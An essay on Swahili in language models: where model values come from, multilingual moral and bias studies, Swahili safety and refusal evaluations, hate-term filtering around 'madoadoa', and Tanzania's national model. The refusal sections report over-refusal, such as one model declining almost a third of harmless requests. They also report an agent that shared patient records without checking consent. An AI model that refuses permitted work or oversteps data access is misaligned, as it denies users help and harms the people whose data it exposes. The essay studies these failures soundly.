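A model trained on many sermons can continue a sermon, but it won't necessarily preach when asked for advice. Whether it does depends on which of three parts of its training shapes the answer.

The best evidence that Swahili pretraining text can change a model's opinions comes from a study of Chinese text. Li and colleagues report that Waight and others (2026) continued pretraining models on Chinese state-coordinated media and found that the models became more favourable towards the Chinese government. That experiment changed what the text said, so it supports an effect of content and publisher but doesn't show that a dialect carries values.

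Raters who choose between answers in post-training reward certain values as well as certain wordings. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) tested fifteen values on fairly small models and found that the stage of post-training strongly affected how much a model picked them up. All the experiments were in English, so they don't show whether a preference taught in English carries over to Swahili.

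A model could learn its values mainly from English and express them in whatever language the user writes. The difference in the amount of text makes this plausible. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) cites figures of about 42.6% of Common Crawl for English and about 0.01% for Swahili.

The three explanations predict different things:

| Source of the values | Swahili answers compared with English ones | Models from different developers | Effect of post-training |
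|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili pretraining text | Lean towards whoever published the Swahili text | Lean the same way, because they learn from much of the same web | Differences exist beforehand |
| Raters | Differ if other people judge the Swahili answers | Differ with each developer's raters and instructions | Differences appear afterwards |
| Carry-over from English | Nearly the same | Alike where the English training is alike | English habits appear in Swahili too |

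### Dilemmas in Swahili

The early studies used models that developers have since replaced, but the studies show how hard it is to tell a value from a mistake. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 four dilemmas in seven languages, including Swahili. In one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford. The models answered first without guidance, then under a stated policy, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality.

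GPT-4 gave the answer the policy required 93.3% of the time in English and 71.5% in Swahili, while Llama 2 fell from 78.0% to 41.2%. These figures measure how well a model applies a principle it is given, so they are weak evidence of its own values. The answers models gave without a policy are more relevant. On one dilemma, GPT-4 usually gave the opposite answer in other languages to its answer in English. But in Swahili, its most common answer to that dilemma came up only 56.6% of the time when the researchers reordered the options, so the answer was hardly stable. The study had no human comparison group, and Agarwal and colleagues could not tell cultural differences from poor performance.

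Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, did have human answers, about 40 million of them. These came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers put 460 such scenarios to 19 models in each of 107 languages, using machine translation. They recorded six preferences, such as how often a model saved the young over the old or more lives over fewer. They then measured the distance between the model's preferences and people's:

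distance = √ Σ (*p*_model − *p*_human)²

Each *p* is a proportion between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the six preferences. The distance ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to about 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6.

Preferences varied by language. The model that best matched people's preferences gave animals' lives more weight in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. Jin and colleagues found no sign that models matched people worse in languages with fewer speakers, and concluded that low-resource languages were not at a disadvantage. But the number of speakers is a poor measure of a language's resources. Swahili has many speakers but little text, while Icelandic has few speakers but a long written tradition.

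Neither study compared varieties of Swahili. Google Translate produced the prompts for both, so each tested whatever Swahili that service writes.

### What the studies of 2026 found

Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 sentence openings in English and in Swahili, such as "If a woman was successful, people would think". A third model judged whether each completion contained a stereotype. Overall, the rates hardly differed between the languages, at 43.4% in English and 44.8% in Swahili for GPT-5.2, and 37.9% and 38.0% for Gemini. On race and ethnicity, however, GPT-5.2's rate was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili.

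The same judge rated fewer than half of the paired completions as having the same meaning. Gemini's English completion described a successful woman as "bossy or difficult", while its Swahili completion suggested that she had perhaps been lucky or had help. The judge counted the two as different, although both belittle her. The study also has no baseline for how often two wordings of the same English prompt produce different completions, so the low similarity can't be attributed to language alone.

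Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model represents a social group separately in each language or has one representation and expresses it differently. In Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, they found that predictions for the English and Swahili versions moved further apart from layer to layer, which they took as support for separate representations. This support is weak, because a model about to write Swahili has to predict different words from one about to write English, even if it represents the group the same way in both languages.

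Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, ran a larger test, which also included Swahili. It covered 16 languages, 14 topics and 11 models from nine developers. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained software to tell that model's "for" passages from its "against" passages, then used it to place the neutral ones on the scale between them. The method needs no outside definition of left and right, because each model's own passages set both ends of its scale.

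The wording of the prompts within a single combination of model, language and topic accounted for 88% of the variation. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Language therefore explained about 7% of all the variation, which is small for any one answer but about five times the share explained by the choice of model.

The models also changed in similar ways. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern across languages and topics with a correlation of 0.61. This similarity is what we would expect from pretraining, and the opposite of what differing raters would produce. But every model received the same translated prompts, so an odd translation would shift all of them in the same direction.

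The table shows some of the average scores. A negative score means the neutral passages were closer to the case against than in other languages.

| Topic | Swahili | English | Range over 16 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.63 to +0.39 |
| Social media | −0.44 | +0.37 | −0.44 to +0.37 |
| Gender equality | −0.44 | +0.23 | −0.57 to +0.47 |
| Democracy | −0.06 | +0.52 | −0.96 to +0.71 |
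| Healthcare | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.70 to +0.36 |
| Religion | +0.11 | 0.00 | −0.44 to +0.37 |

The Swahili and English scores are at opposite ends on the topic of social media, and English is the outlier on healthcare. Across all fourteen topics, the Swahili scores don't rise and fall with the English ones, which counts against a simple carry-over between the two languages.

These scores can't be read as Swahili opinions. On crime, the models argued for or against "security measures", and on social media for or against "online content", so it is hard to say what a negative score on either would mean. Swahili scores are negative on twelve of the fourteen topics, as might happen if a poor translation of a common word such as "opposing" affected them all. An automatic check of the translated phrases found more problems in Swahili than in any other language, 19 out of 118. Amayuelas and colleagues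 estimated that swapping one such word for a synonym moved the scores by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole language effect, but it could explain much of Swahili's part in it.

### Do the answers match the speakers?

Even if a model's values change with the language, they may not move closer to those of its speakers. Amayuelas and colleagues compared their scores with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion and family. They found no reliable correlation on any of the eleven topics they could match, but with only 16 languages, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

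The survey is a particularly poor measure of Swahili speakers' values. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) records that its latest wave covered Kenya, with a questionnaire in Swahili. The wave did not cover Tanzania or the DR Congo, so a study that uses it to represent "Swahili values" is in practice using Kenyans' answers. Most studies don't do even this. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 of the survey's questions to four leading models and paired Kenya with English. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) represents sub-Saharan Africa by Nigeria, also in English.

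The trolley study has a different gap. Jin and colleagues suggest combining languages into country scores, with Swahili representing all of Tanzania, a mixture of English and Swahili representing Kenya, and French alone representing the DR Congo. Under this scheme, the choices of Swahili speakers in Bukavu or Lubumbashi would never count in judging a model's Swahili. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that translation tools ignore dialects and that this limits any conclusion about countries.

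Better data exist for part of the region. Afrobarometer, which surveys African countries on politics and society, interviewed 1,200 to 2,400 people in each of 39 countries in its ninth round, according to *SimBench* (2025). It reports results for Kenyans and Tanzanians separately. Researchers studying eastern Congo would probably have to run their own survey, since a national sample mixes the Swahili-speaking east with the Lingala-speaking west.

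Users can also encounter values that the model never learned in training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. When Li and colleagues gave models state-media articles to consult on territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards the claims of the country that published them. English-language articles written for foreign readers had the strongest effect. A Swahili speaker who asks about a border could therefore get a government's view through a search, whatever was in the training corpus.

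### The same values in every language?

A rival view is that current models have much the same values in every language, because developers do most of their post-training in English. If so, a model's answer in Swahili about a cousin who takes bribes would express much the same values as its answer in English, and neither the dialect nor the sermons in the Swahili corpus would affect those values much.

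There is good evidence that the language of a prompt often has little effect on a model's answers. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts by scoring models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as how far a society accepts inequality or avoids uncertainty. For most dimensions and models, the language made no statistically significant difference. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had four models score countries' political histories and found that translating the prompts into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish or Arabic had little effect on the scores. The models often reasoned in English even when prompted in another language.

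Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested the rival view. They reasoned that if pretraining supplies the values, a model's Danish answers should resemble Danes' opinions, and if English post-training does, the answers should resemble Americans'. They asked three Google models and three OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on subjects such as work, family and religion, then compared the share in favour with real survey results.

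Dutch answers leaned towards American opinion in five of the six models, Danish answers in three and Portuguese answers in none. Neither explanation fits all of this. The models also gave different answers when the researchers reworded a question, and a model's consistency predicted how well it matched people better than its skill in the language did. The test has a further weakness, since simulated survey answers reflect a model's picture of the public, which may differ from the values in its own advice.

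Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, found evidence for both sides in two preregistered studies. He asked six leading models to rate how acceptable certain acts were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages from Danish to Bengali, but not Swahili. In one study the questions named the issue openly, such as whether it is acceptable to make an informal payment to an official to get a permit. Across 48,128 ratings, the differences between languages were no larger on these questions than on private matters like deceiving a friend.

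His other study added stories in which a corrupt or unreliable institution was only implied. Answers differed more between languages on these stories than on private matters. Danish and Japanese answers were stricter about some of the acts, and Hindi and Bengali answers were more lenient. Powdthavee suggests that post-training teaches a uniform response to words like "bribe" and that differences between languages reappear when such words are missing.

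This fits much of the other evidence, but the results are fragile. The main planned comparison, between the implied and the open versions, was not statistically significant. Answers in the implied version did not reliably follow how well institutions work in the speakers' countries, and Chinese answers in particular resembled Danish ones. Powdthavee also cites work that found models give more Western than Chinese answers even in Mandarin, which supports the rival view. The differences were also small, and in the implied version the ratings of the nine languages had a standard deviation of at most about a third of a point.

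Two other studies count against the claim of uniform values. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tracked moral vocabulary through models' explanations and found it strong and steady in English and Chinese but weaker in Hindi. The Hindi explanations were also shorter, so a lack of fluency could explain part of the difference. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gives the example of a parental ultimatum, where the priority shifts from equality in English to loyalty in Chinese.

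On present evidence, the rival view works better for direct moral questions than for open-ended writing. A chatbot will probably give much the same answer in Swahili as in English when asked whether bribery is wrong, but it may emphasise different things in each language when asked to write an article about crime. The question in the trader's case explicitly mentions a bribe, so I expect the Swahili and English advice to be similar.

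### An experiment that could separate variety from content

No published study appears to have varied the dialect of Swahili text while holding its values constant. Researchers could do so by training copies of one open model on texts they control. They might write 1,000 short documents that put duty to relatives above official rules, and 1,000 on the same subjects that put the rules first. Speakers would then render every document in Standard Swahili, Congo Swahili and Sheng. Further pretraining on each set would produce six models:

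| Content of the documents | Standard Swahili | Congo Swahili | Sheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives before rules | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| Rules before relatives | Model D | Model E | Model F |

Comparing A with D would measure the effect of content within one variety. Comparing A, B and C would measure the effect of variety when the content is the same.

The researchers would then give every model the same dilemmas in all three varieties and in English. If Model B favoured relatives only when asked in Congo Swahili, the variety would be acting as a cue for the values in its texts, and a user's dialect would affect the advice. If it did so in every language, the values would have spread beyond Congo Swahili, and the dialect of the training text would matter little. The researchers would also rewrite the documents as sermons and as chats to test whether register is a stronger cue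 than dialect.

Giving all six models identical post-training in English would test the rival view, which predicts that their answers would then converge. Repeating the post-training with Swahili examples judged by Kenyan, Tanzanian or Congolese raters would show how much the raters can change the answers. Researchers could also use the method of *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, in which a model reads a dilemma in one language and reasons in another, to see which of the two languages changes its judgement.

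Each dilemma would need many wordings, because in the figures from Amayuelas and colleagues the standard deviation between prompts is about 3.4 times the standard deviation due to language. Averaging ten wordings leaves a random error about as large as the language effect, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about a third of that effect.

A simpler test, requiring no training, would give an existing chatbot the same dilemmas in three varieties. It would show whether a user's dialect changes the advice but not why. The model might have learned the values of Congolese texts, or it might have guessed that the user was Congolese and applied a stereotype, as models did with writers of German dialects.

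Researchers would also need to find out whether people who use different varieties differ in their values. They could adapt the Kenyan survey behind *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, in which the same people answered scored questions about doctors and wrote freely about them in Swahili. Their word choice was related to their ethnic group. A similar survey in Nairobi, Zanzibar and Bukavu could ask about family, law and religion and record which variety each person wrote. If Nairobians who write Sheng gave the same answers as neighbours of the same age and income who write Standard Swahili, a model would have no separate values to learn from Sheng.

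## Refusals in Swahili and in slang

In post-training, developers teach a chatbot which requests to decline and how to word the refusal, largely with English examples. Either can go wrong without the other. A chatbot may politely refuse a harmless question, or refuse a request it should decline but in Swahili that sounds curt.

There are two ways to be wrong about what to decline. One is to answer a harmful request, for example by explaining how to forge an identity card. The other is *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. Researchers usually measure each as a share:

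harmful-answer rate = harmful requests answered / all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses everything has a harmful-answer rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much alone. A model that writes a low-resource language badly may reply to a harmful request with nonsense. A test that counts only harmful answers will score that reply as a success, even though the model didn't refuse.

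### Kenya's part in the joint tests

In January 2026 a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, published a joint test in ten languages, ranging from English, French and Mandarin to Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, which the institutes call Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* covers two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and labels their results A and B without revealing which is which. The institutes did the work around the start of 2025, so the models are old.

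Apart from tests of deliberate manipulation, the set had 448 prompts: 148 on privacy and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. Some were harmless questions on the same subjects. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Staff at the institutes then judged the answers, and their verdict counted where they disagreed with the model. Kenya's institute handled the Swahili.

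Across all languages and tests, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Other languages mostly did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. But on privacy, English trailed the best of the other languages by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm, so a Swahili speaker's safety depended more on the model than on the language.

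The Kenyan team's notes describe the faults in the answers. Many mixed Swahili with English, and several were entirely in English. Some misread the question, and a few repeated it. When one user asked what to do about a hacked online tax account, the answer explained how to view past transactions.

Refusals were inconsistent too. One model tended to refuse outright, while the other often suggested something legal instead. In some cases a model plainly refused in English, but in Swahili it gave partial help before refusing. One reply to a request for illegal instructions listed some of the steps before stating that they were illegal. The team gives examples rather than counts, so the notes don't show how often these failures occur.

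The judge model also made mistakes in Swahili, such as marking an answer that began *Samahani, siwezi...* ("Sorry, I can't...") as not a refusal. But its verdicts differed from the human ones in no more than about 5% of Swahili cases, compared with 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The Swahili figure may be too low. Japan's institute pointed out that annotators could see the automatic verdicts while they made their own, which would have nudged them towards agreeing.

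### Agents that act in Swahili

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as sending an email or searching a file. When an agent wrongly agrees to a request, it acts on it, whereas a chatbot would only describe the action. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's next exercise, which gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or the leaking of sensitive information, and Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

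On harmful tasks, the agent passed only by refusing outright. On harmless tasks that were easy to handle carelessly, it had to complete the task safely or ask for clarification. The table compares the Kenyan team's Swahili results with the Japanese team's count for English.

| Agent and task | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger), harmful tasks | 49% | 33% |
| Model B (smaller), harmful tasks | 33% | 13% |
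| Model A, harmless tasks | 68% | 72% |
| Model B, harmless tasks | 28% | 28% |

Both agents refused far fewer harmful tasks in Swahili than in English but did as well on harmless ones, which suggests that poor Swahili alone does not explain their weaker refusals. However, the harmless rows cover only 25 tasks each, and the two annotation teams judged them differently. Australian annotators passed 12% of Model B's harmless English tasks, while Japanese annotators passed 28%. The teams' English figures were close on harmful tasks, so the upper half of the table is more trustworthy. Many harmless tasks failed when a tool broke, so the low scores on them don't measure over-refusal.

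Model B kept to Swahili in only 74% of its Swahili tasks and often switched to English while reasoning. Model A always kept to Swahili but sometimes showed poor judgement, compiling and sharing patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed.

Two judge models disagreed with the Kenyan annotators in 39.6% of cases. The jump from the earlier test is probably due in part to the organisers no longer showing annotators the automatic verdicts. Agents' actions are also harder to judge than answers. Anyone who relies on a model to check Swahili refusals should have Swahili speakers check a sample.

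### Do safeguards still lag behind English?

Models have tended to answer more harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that they often do so while still answering harmless requests normally. In the newest figures, from October 2026, the gap between languages has nearly closed in the strongest models but remains wide in many smaller ones.

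*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten African languages, including Swahili, with English. A model wrote situations set in particular African countries, then two harmless and two harmful requests for each, so that only the intent changed. Three native speakers per language labelled every request as safe or unsafe. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how they handled the risk and for language quality. The table gives averages over the ten African languages.

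| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap in risk handling is 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024. The judge and Luna, the top-scoring model, both come from OpenAI. This may favor Luna a little, but it could hardly explain such a large difference between the models. Swahili has more text than most of the other nine languages, so its results may well be better than these averages.

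Many of the weaker models' failures were what Azime and colleagues call incidental non-assistance. The model did not help with a harmful request, but only because its answer was incomplete, irrelevant or incoherent.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured both errors in 60 languages. They took 200 harmful English requests, translated them, and made harmless versions by replacing only the dangerous words.

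| Model | Harmful requests answered, English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo fits the old pattern, answering none of the harmful requests in English but about one in seven after translation. Llama 3.3 answered more of them in English than after translation. GPT-OSS hardly ever answers a harmful request in any language, but it also refuses almost a third of harmless ones. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, since safety experts who reviewed a sample of the supposedly harmless requests agreed that only 65% were harmless.

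Gemma 4 31B looks no worse outside English in this table, but 19 points worse in the African one. The two tables cover different languages and use different measures. Neuwinger and colleagues count harmful answers, so a muddled reply doesn't count against the model, whereas the African test marks it down. The African test is closer to the experience of someone who needs help in Swahili.

### Literal and everyday Swahili

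All these tests treat Swahili as one language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, come closest to comparing kinds of Swahili. They translated harmful questions literally, then had native speakers rewrite them in everyday wording. In one pair, "fake account" is *akaunti bandia* in the literal version and *akaunti feki*, from the English "fake", in the everyday one.

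They looked at the internal activity of small models rather than at their answers. For each language they subtracted a model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The difference, *r*, is a list of numbers that represents how the model registers harm. They then calculated how much of the English pattern reappeared in Swahili:

share retained = (*r*_English · *r*_Swahili) / (*r*_English · *r*_English) × 100

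A score of 100% would mean that Swahili prompts moved the model as far in the English direction as English prompts do. A Llama model scored 27.3% for literal Swahili and 27.7% for everyday Swahili, Mistral scored −7.4% and −7.7%, and Qwen 2.5 scored −1.1% and −2.3%. The scores differed much more between models than between the two kinds of Swahili.

This is mildly reassuring about everyday phrasing, but the annotators considered both versions normal Swahili, and a message in Sheng could be much further from either. The measure is also not direct evidence about behaviour, since a model might register harm in Swahili through a different pattern than in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* finds that signs of harmfulness remain readable inside a model in lower-resource languages, and locates the failure in the step from recognising harm to refusing.

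### Madoadoa

Many products back up the chatbot's own refusals with a list of forbidden words or a classifier, a smaller program that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Both depend on knowing what words mean to the people who use them.

*Madoadoa* is ordinary Swahili for spots or stains. In Kenyan politics it can also mean people who live in an area where another ethnic group dominates. Shahidi News (2022) reports its use against a community in the Rift Valley during the violence that followed the 2007 election, in which more than 1,000 people died. After that violence, the state set up the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC). In April 2022, four months before another election, the NCIC published *Hatelex*, a list of hate terms that includes *madoadoa*. The list drew on an online survey of 523 people and discussions with 187 more.

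The word also spread online. Mozilla Foundation's *Disinformation on TikTok gaslights political tensions ahead of Kenya's 2022 elections* describes videos that applied it to whole ethnic communities.

Suppose that a word list and a classifier that has learned only the dictionary meaning both check messages containing *madoadoa*:

| Message | Word list | Classifier with the dictionary meaning |
|---|---|---|
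| A parent asks about *madoadoa* on a child's skin | Wrongly blocks it | Rightly passes it |
| A speaker urges neighbours to "remove the *madoadoa*" before a vote | Rightly blocks it | Misses the threat |
| A family asks for help because neighbours call them *madoadoa* | Wrongly blocks it | Passes it, but the chatbot may offer advice about skin |

The family's message is the worst one to block, because the list is meant to protect them. Telling the messages apart requires reading the rest of the sentence, and sometimes knowing the place and date. Blocking the word might be reasonable in the comments under a campaign video in an election month, but would nearly always be a mistake in a clinic's chatbot.

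The commission warns in its list that the terms can appear in innocent contexts, that neutral words can turn hateful, and that people may drop a word once it is on a public list. But at the launch, its chairman said the words were now banned at rallies, in social media posts and on political talk shows, according to The Star's *NCIC lists sipangwingwi, kama mbaya mbaya as hate speech* (2022). Nation's *Explaining Hatelex, a lexicon of hate speech terms in Kenya* states that the list is not a legal ban, only a record of words that people have used hatefully outside their normal sense. A developer who loaded the list into a filter would be treating the words as banned, as the chairman did.

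*Madoadoa* is in the list's Swahili section, and its spelling and grammar are standard. A model trained on Standard Swahili will have seen the word, but mostly on pages about skin, cloth or plants. Slang is a different problem because the model may hardly have seen the word at all. The list has a separate section for Sheng, with entries such as *hatupangwingwi*, "no one can arrange us". The commission reads it as aimed at families and communities that have long held power, but The Star describes the related *sipangwingwi* as a popular phrase. A chatbot that refused to put that phrase in a song would annoy many people who meant no offence.

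Kenyans also disagree about slang. *Tugege* became a popular insult around the 2022 election. In a public comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews the decisions of the social media company Meta, Herur (2025) objects that Meta took the word as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people in particular, while Kenyan definitions mention no ethnic group. Herur adds that the commission left the word off its 2022 list and later denied planning to ban it. Another comment, from TLJT (2025), lists *tugege* with *madoadoa* as coded language that caused violence. Each comment presents one side's view, and a rater from outside Kenya would have little basis for choosing between them.

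### Who labelled Swahili hate speech

Classifiers learn such distinctions from examples that people have labelled. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the main collections of these examples and covers 15 African languages. Trained native speakers labelled social media posts as hateful, abusive or neutral. They labelled a post hateful if it attacked people for an attribute such as ethnicity, religion or politics, and marked which attribute it targeted.

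Five people labelled the Swahili posts, with three labelling each post and a majority vote deciding the label. The dataset has 3,974 hateful posts, 7,708 abusive ones and 9,410 neutral ones. Ethnicity was by far the most common target, with 2,799 posts. The researchers took the posts from older datasets on misinformation, sentiment and hate speech and relabelled them, keeping only the negative posts from the sentiment dataset. According to Amol and colleagues, one source was a set of 260,000 tweets that mixed Swahili with English and other Kenyan languages, so the collection probably contains a good deal of Kenyan usage.

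Agreement among the Swahili annotators was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, lower than in every other language except Somali and Tigrinya. With three labels to choose from, the score converts to the share of matching pairs of labels as follows:

matching share = 0.55 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 ≈ 0.70

Two annotators who read the same Swahili post chose different labels about three times in ten. Some of that disagreement is about where abuse becomes hate, and some could come from words that mean different things in different places. Muhammad and colleagues give a Nigerian example, *aboki*, which means "friend" in the north and can be an insult in the south. They released the individual labels, so researchers can look for such words instead of treating the majority label as correct.

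Despite the disagreement, classifiers did better on Swahili than on any other language in the collection. The best scored 91.7 out of 100, against 84.6 for GPT-4o with twenty examples. This result is a little suspicious because the posts came from datasets with different purposes, and a classifier could score well partly by recognising which dataset a post came from. Its accuracy on next year's slang might be much lower. The researchers warn against using models trained on the data to remove posts automatically, and want native or near-native speakers to take part in decisions.

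General-purpose models are now often better than specialised classifiers at separating safe from unsafe requests. When Azime and colleagues tested both, almost half of the classifiers scored 53 out of 100 or lower in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the others mostly flagged harmless requests. The commercial chatbots made far fewer errors of both kinds. Adding an old English-centred classifier to a strong Swahili chatbot could therefore increase over-refusal without making anyone safer.

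### How to say no in Swahili

English-speaking chatbots often decline with "I can't help with that". A direct Swahili equivalent is *Siwezi kukusaidia*, "I can't help you", with no greeting, apology or reason. Whether that sounds rude depends on the listener.

The joint tests offer a little evidence on whether direct refusals seem rude in Swahili. The institutes reported that speakers of French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid direct refusals because they seem impolite, but didn't list Swahili. The Kenyan team noted that some Swahili refusals were short and direct without calling them rude, but it was judging their clarity, consistency and safety, so it may not have considered politeness.

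The fieldwork from the coast, Nairobi and Kisangani deals with requests, greetings and criticism, so extending it to refusals is a guess. A bare *siwezi* to an elder would probably seem curt on the coast but might pass without notice in Kisangani. *Samahani*, "sorry", is a cheap improvement almost anywhere. A reason and an alternative help more:

- *Siwezi kukusaidia.* ("I can't help you.")
- *Samahani, siwezi kukusaidia kwa hilo.* ("Sorry, I can't help you with that.")
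- *Samahani, siwezi kukusaidia kwa hilo kwa sababu ni kinyume cha sheria. Naweza kukueleza njia halali.* ("Sorry, I can't help you with that because it is against the law. I can explain a legal way.")

A chatbot could also refuse without saying so. In the Cantonese tests, models sometimes moved straight to a legal alternative without confronting the user. This saves face, but a user who doesn't notice the refusal may think the reply is just a bad answer and ask again. Indirect refusals are also harder to count, since a judge model can miss even an explicit *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't").

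Translation is likely to decide how refusals are worded unless somebody intervenes. For their dataset, Azime and colleagues had a model write refusals in English that explained why it was declining, ran them through Google Translate, and had native speakers correct them for accuracy and naturalness. Training on these answers helped one small model, Tiny Aya Earth, give fewer useless replies and more proper refusals. But a reviewer who corrects a translated refusal will usually keep its order and tone, and a Swahili speaker starting from scratch might have written something different.

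### Refusals nobody has compared

None of the tests described here gives refusal rates for the same request in Standard Swahili, Sheng and Congo Swahili, but the errors could plausibly differ. A model that understands little Sheng might miss a threat, mistake rough but friendly slang for abuse and refuse, or give a useless answer. In Congo Swahili, the main problem may be useless answers, since models have seen so little of it.

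A test would need matched pairs of requests, some harmful and some harmless, with one version in each variety written by speakers typing as they normally would. Annotators would sort the replies into help, refusal and nonsense. The harmless set needs to be large, because over-refusal is fairly rare in good models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% in Standard Swahili to 10% in Sheng, researchers would need about 430 harmless requests in each variety, or somewhat fewer if they compared the pairs directly.

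The politeness of refusals needs a separate, much cheaper test. Raters who were already judging a chatbot's greetings in Zanzibar, Nairobi and Kisangani could also score the three refusals listed above and an indirect one for rudeness, then say whether they thought the chatbot had agreed to help. If the politest refusal were also the most often misunderstood, developers would have to choose between courtesy and clarity, and the right choice might differ between a question about a song and one about an overdose.

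## Who should decide which Swahili a model speaks

Most people who use a chatbot in Swahili get whatever Swahili a large foreign company's web data and raters happened to produce. Conferences in the 1920s chose the Kiunguja dialect as the basis for standard Swahili, but no conference chose the Swahili these chatbots use. Since 2024, governments and firms in Africa have begun to build models specifically for Swahili, and in July 2026 a regional body announced a plan to certify them.

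### Who is deciding now

Tanzania's Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) Commission leads the government's work on a national Swahili model. In October 2024 the commission signed an agreement with Almawave, an Italian company, for a Swahili version of its language model, Velvet, intended for Tanzanian public services. According to Diramakini's *Almawave and the ICT Commission of Tanzania sign an agreement for Velvet* (2024), Almawave supplies Velvet as open source, the commission supplies local data, and the two choose and clean the sources together. Almawave and the commission promised a model "free of bias" but did not mention regional varieties.

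Progress has been slow. Thirteen months after the signing, Almawave's *Digitalization and innovation* (2025) still described the Swahili Velvet as an agreement to support development. Communications minister Angellah Kairuki told parliament in her 2026/27 budget speech that the national model was in its final stages, according to Daily News' *Government develops Kiswahili AI model* (2026). The passages the newspaper reported do not mention Almawave, so it is unclear whether the national model still uses Velvet. By the start of July, the government had not announced a release.

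Neither the agreement nor the minister's speech identifies the training texts. Official prose is a fair guess, because a state agency can get it most easily. *Swahili Corpus*, a collection drawn from official sources, gives an idea of the likely mix. Its twelve files cover subjects such as parliament, laws, government, health and religion, and only one is for social media. Almawave also has a contract to transcribe Tanzanian court sessions, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania, Italian firm partner to develop Swahili AI model*. Witnesses don't speak the way ministries write, so their testimony would add variety, but using it would raise privacy problems.

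Tanzanians give partly cultural and partly commercial reasons for the project. Giliard (2026), in *Kairuki*, reported a speech by Mbelwa Kairuki, the High Commissioner in London, who said Africa "should not merely consume Artificial Intelligence developed elsewhere". Moshi Kakoso, who chairs the parliamentary committee on infrastructure, said, "We speak Kiswahili fluently, but others are benefiting more from the language", referring to neighbouring countries (Daily News, *Bunge committee lauds ICT Commission for marketing Kiswahili*). A project with that aim has little reason to collect Kenyan or Congolese Swahili. This would hardly matter if the model served only Tanzanian offices, but the government also wants to supply local developers with Swahili data (Quenum, 2026, *Tanzania Advances Kiswahili AI Model to Broaden Digital Access*), which would carry the ICT Commission's choices into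 other people's products.

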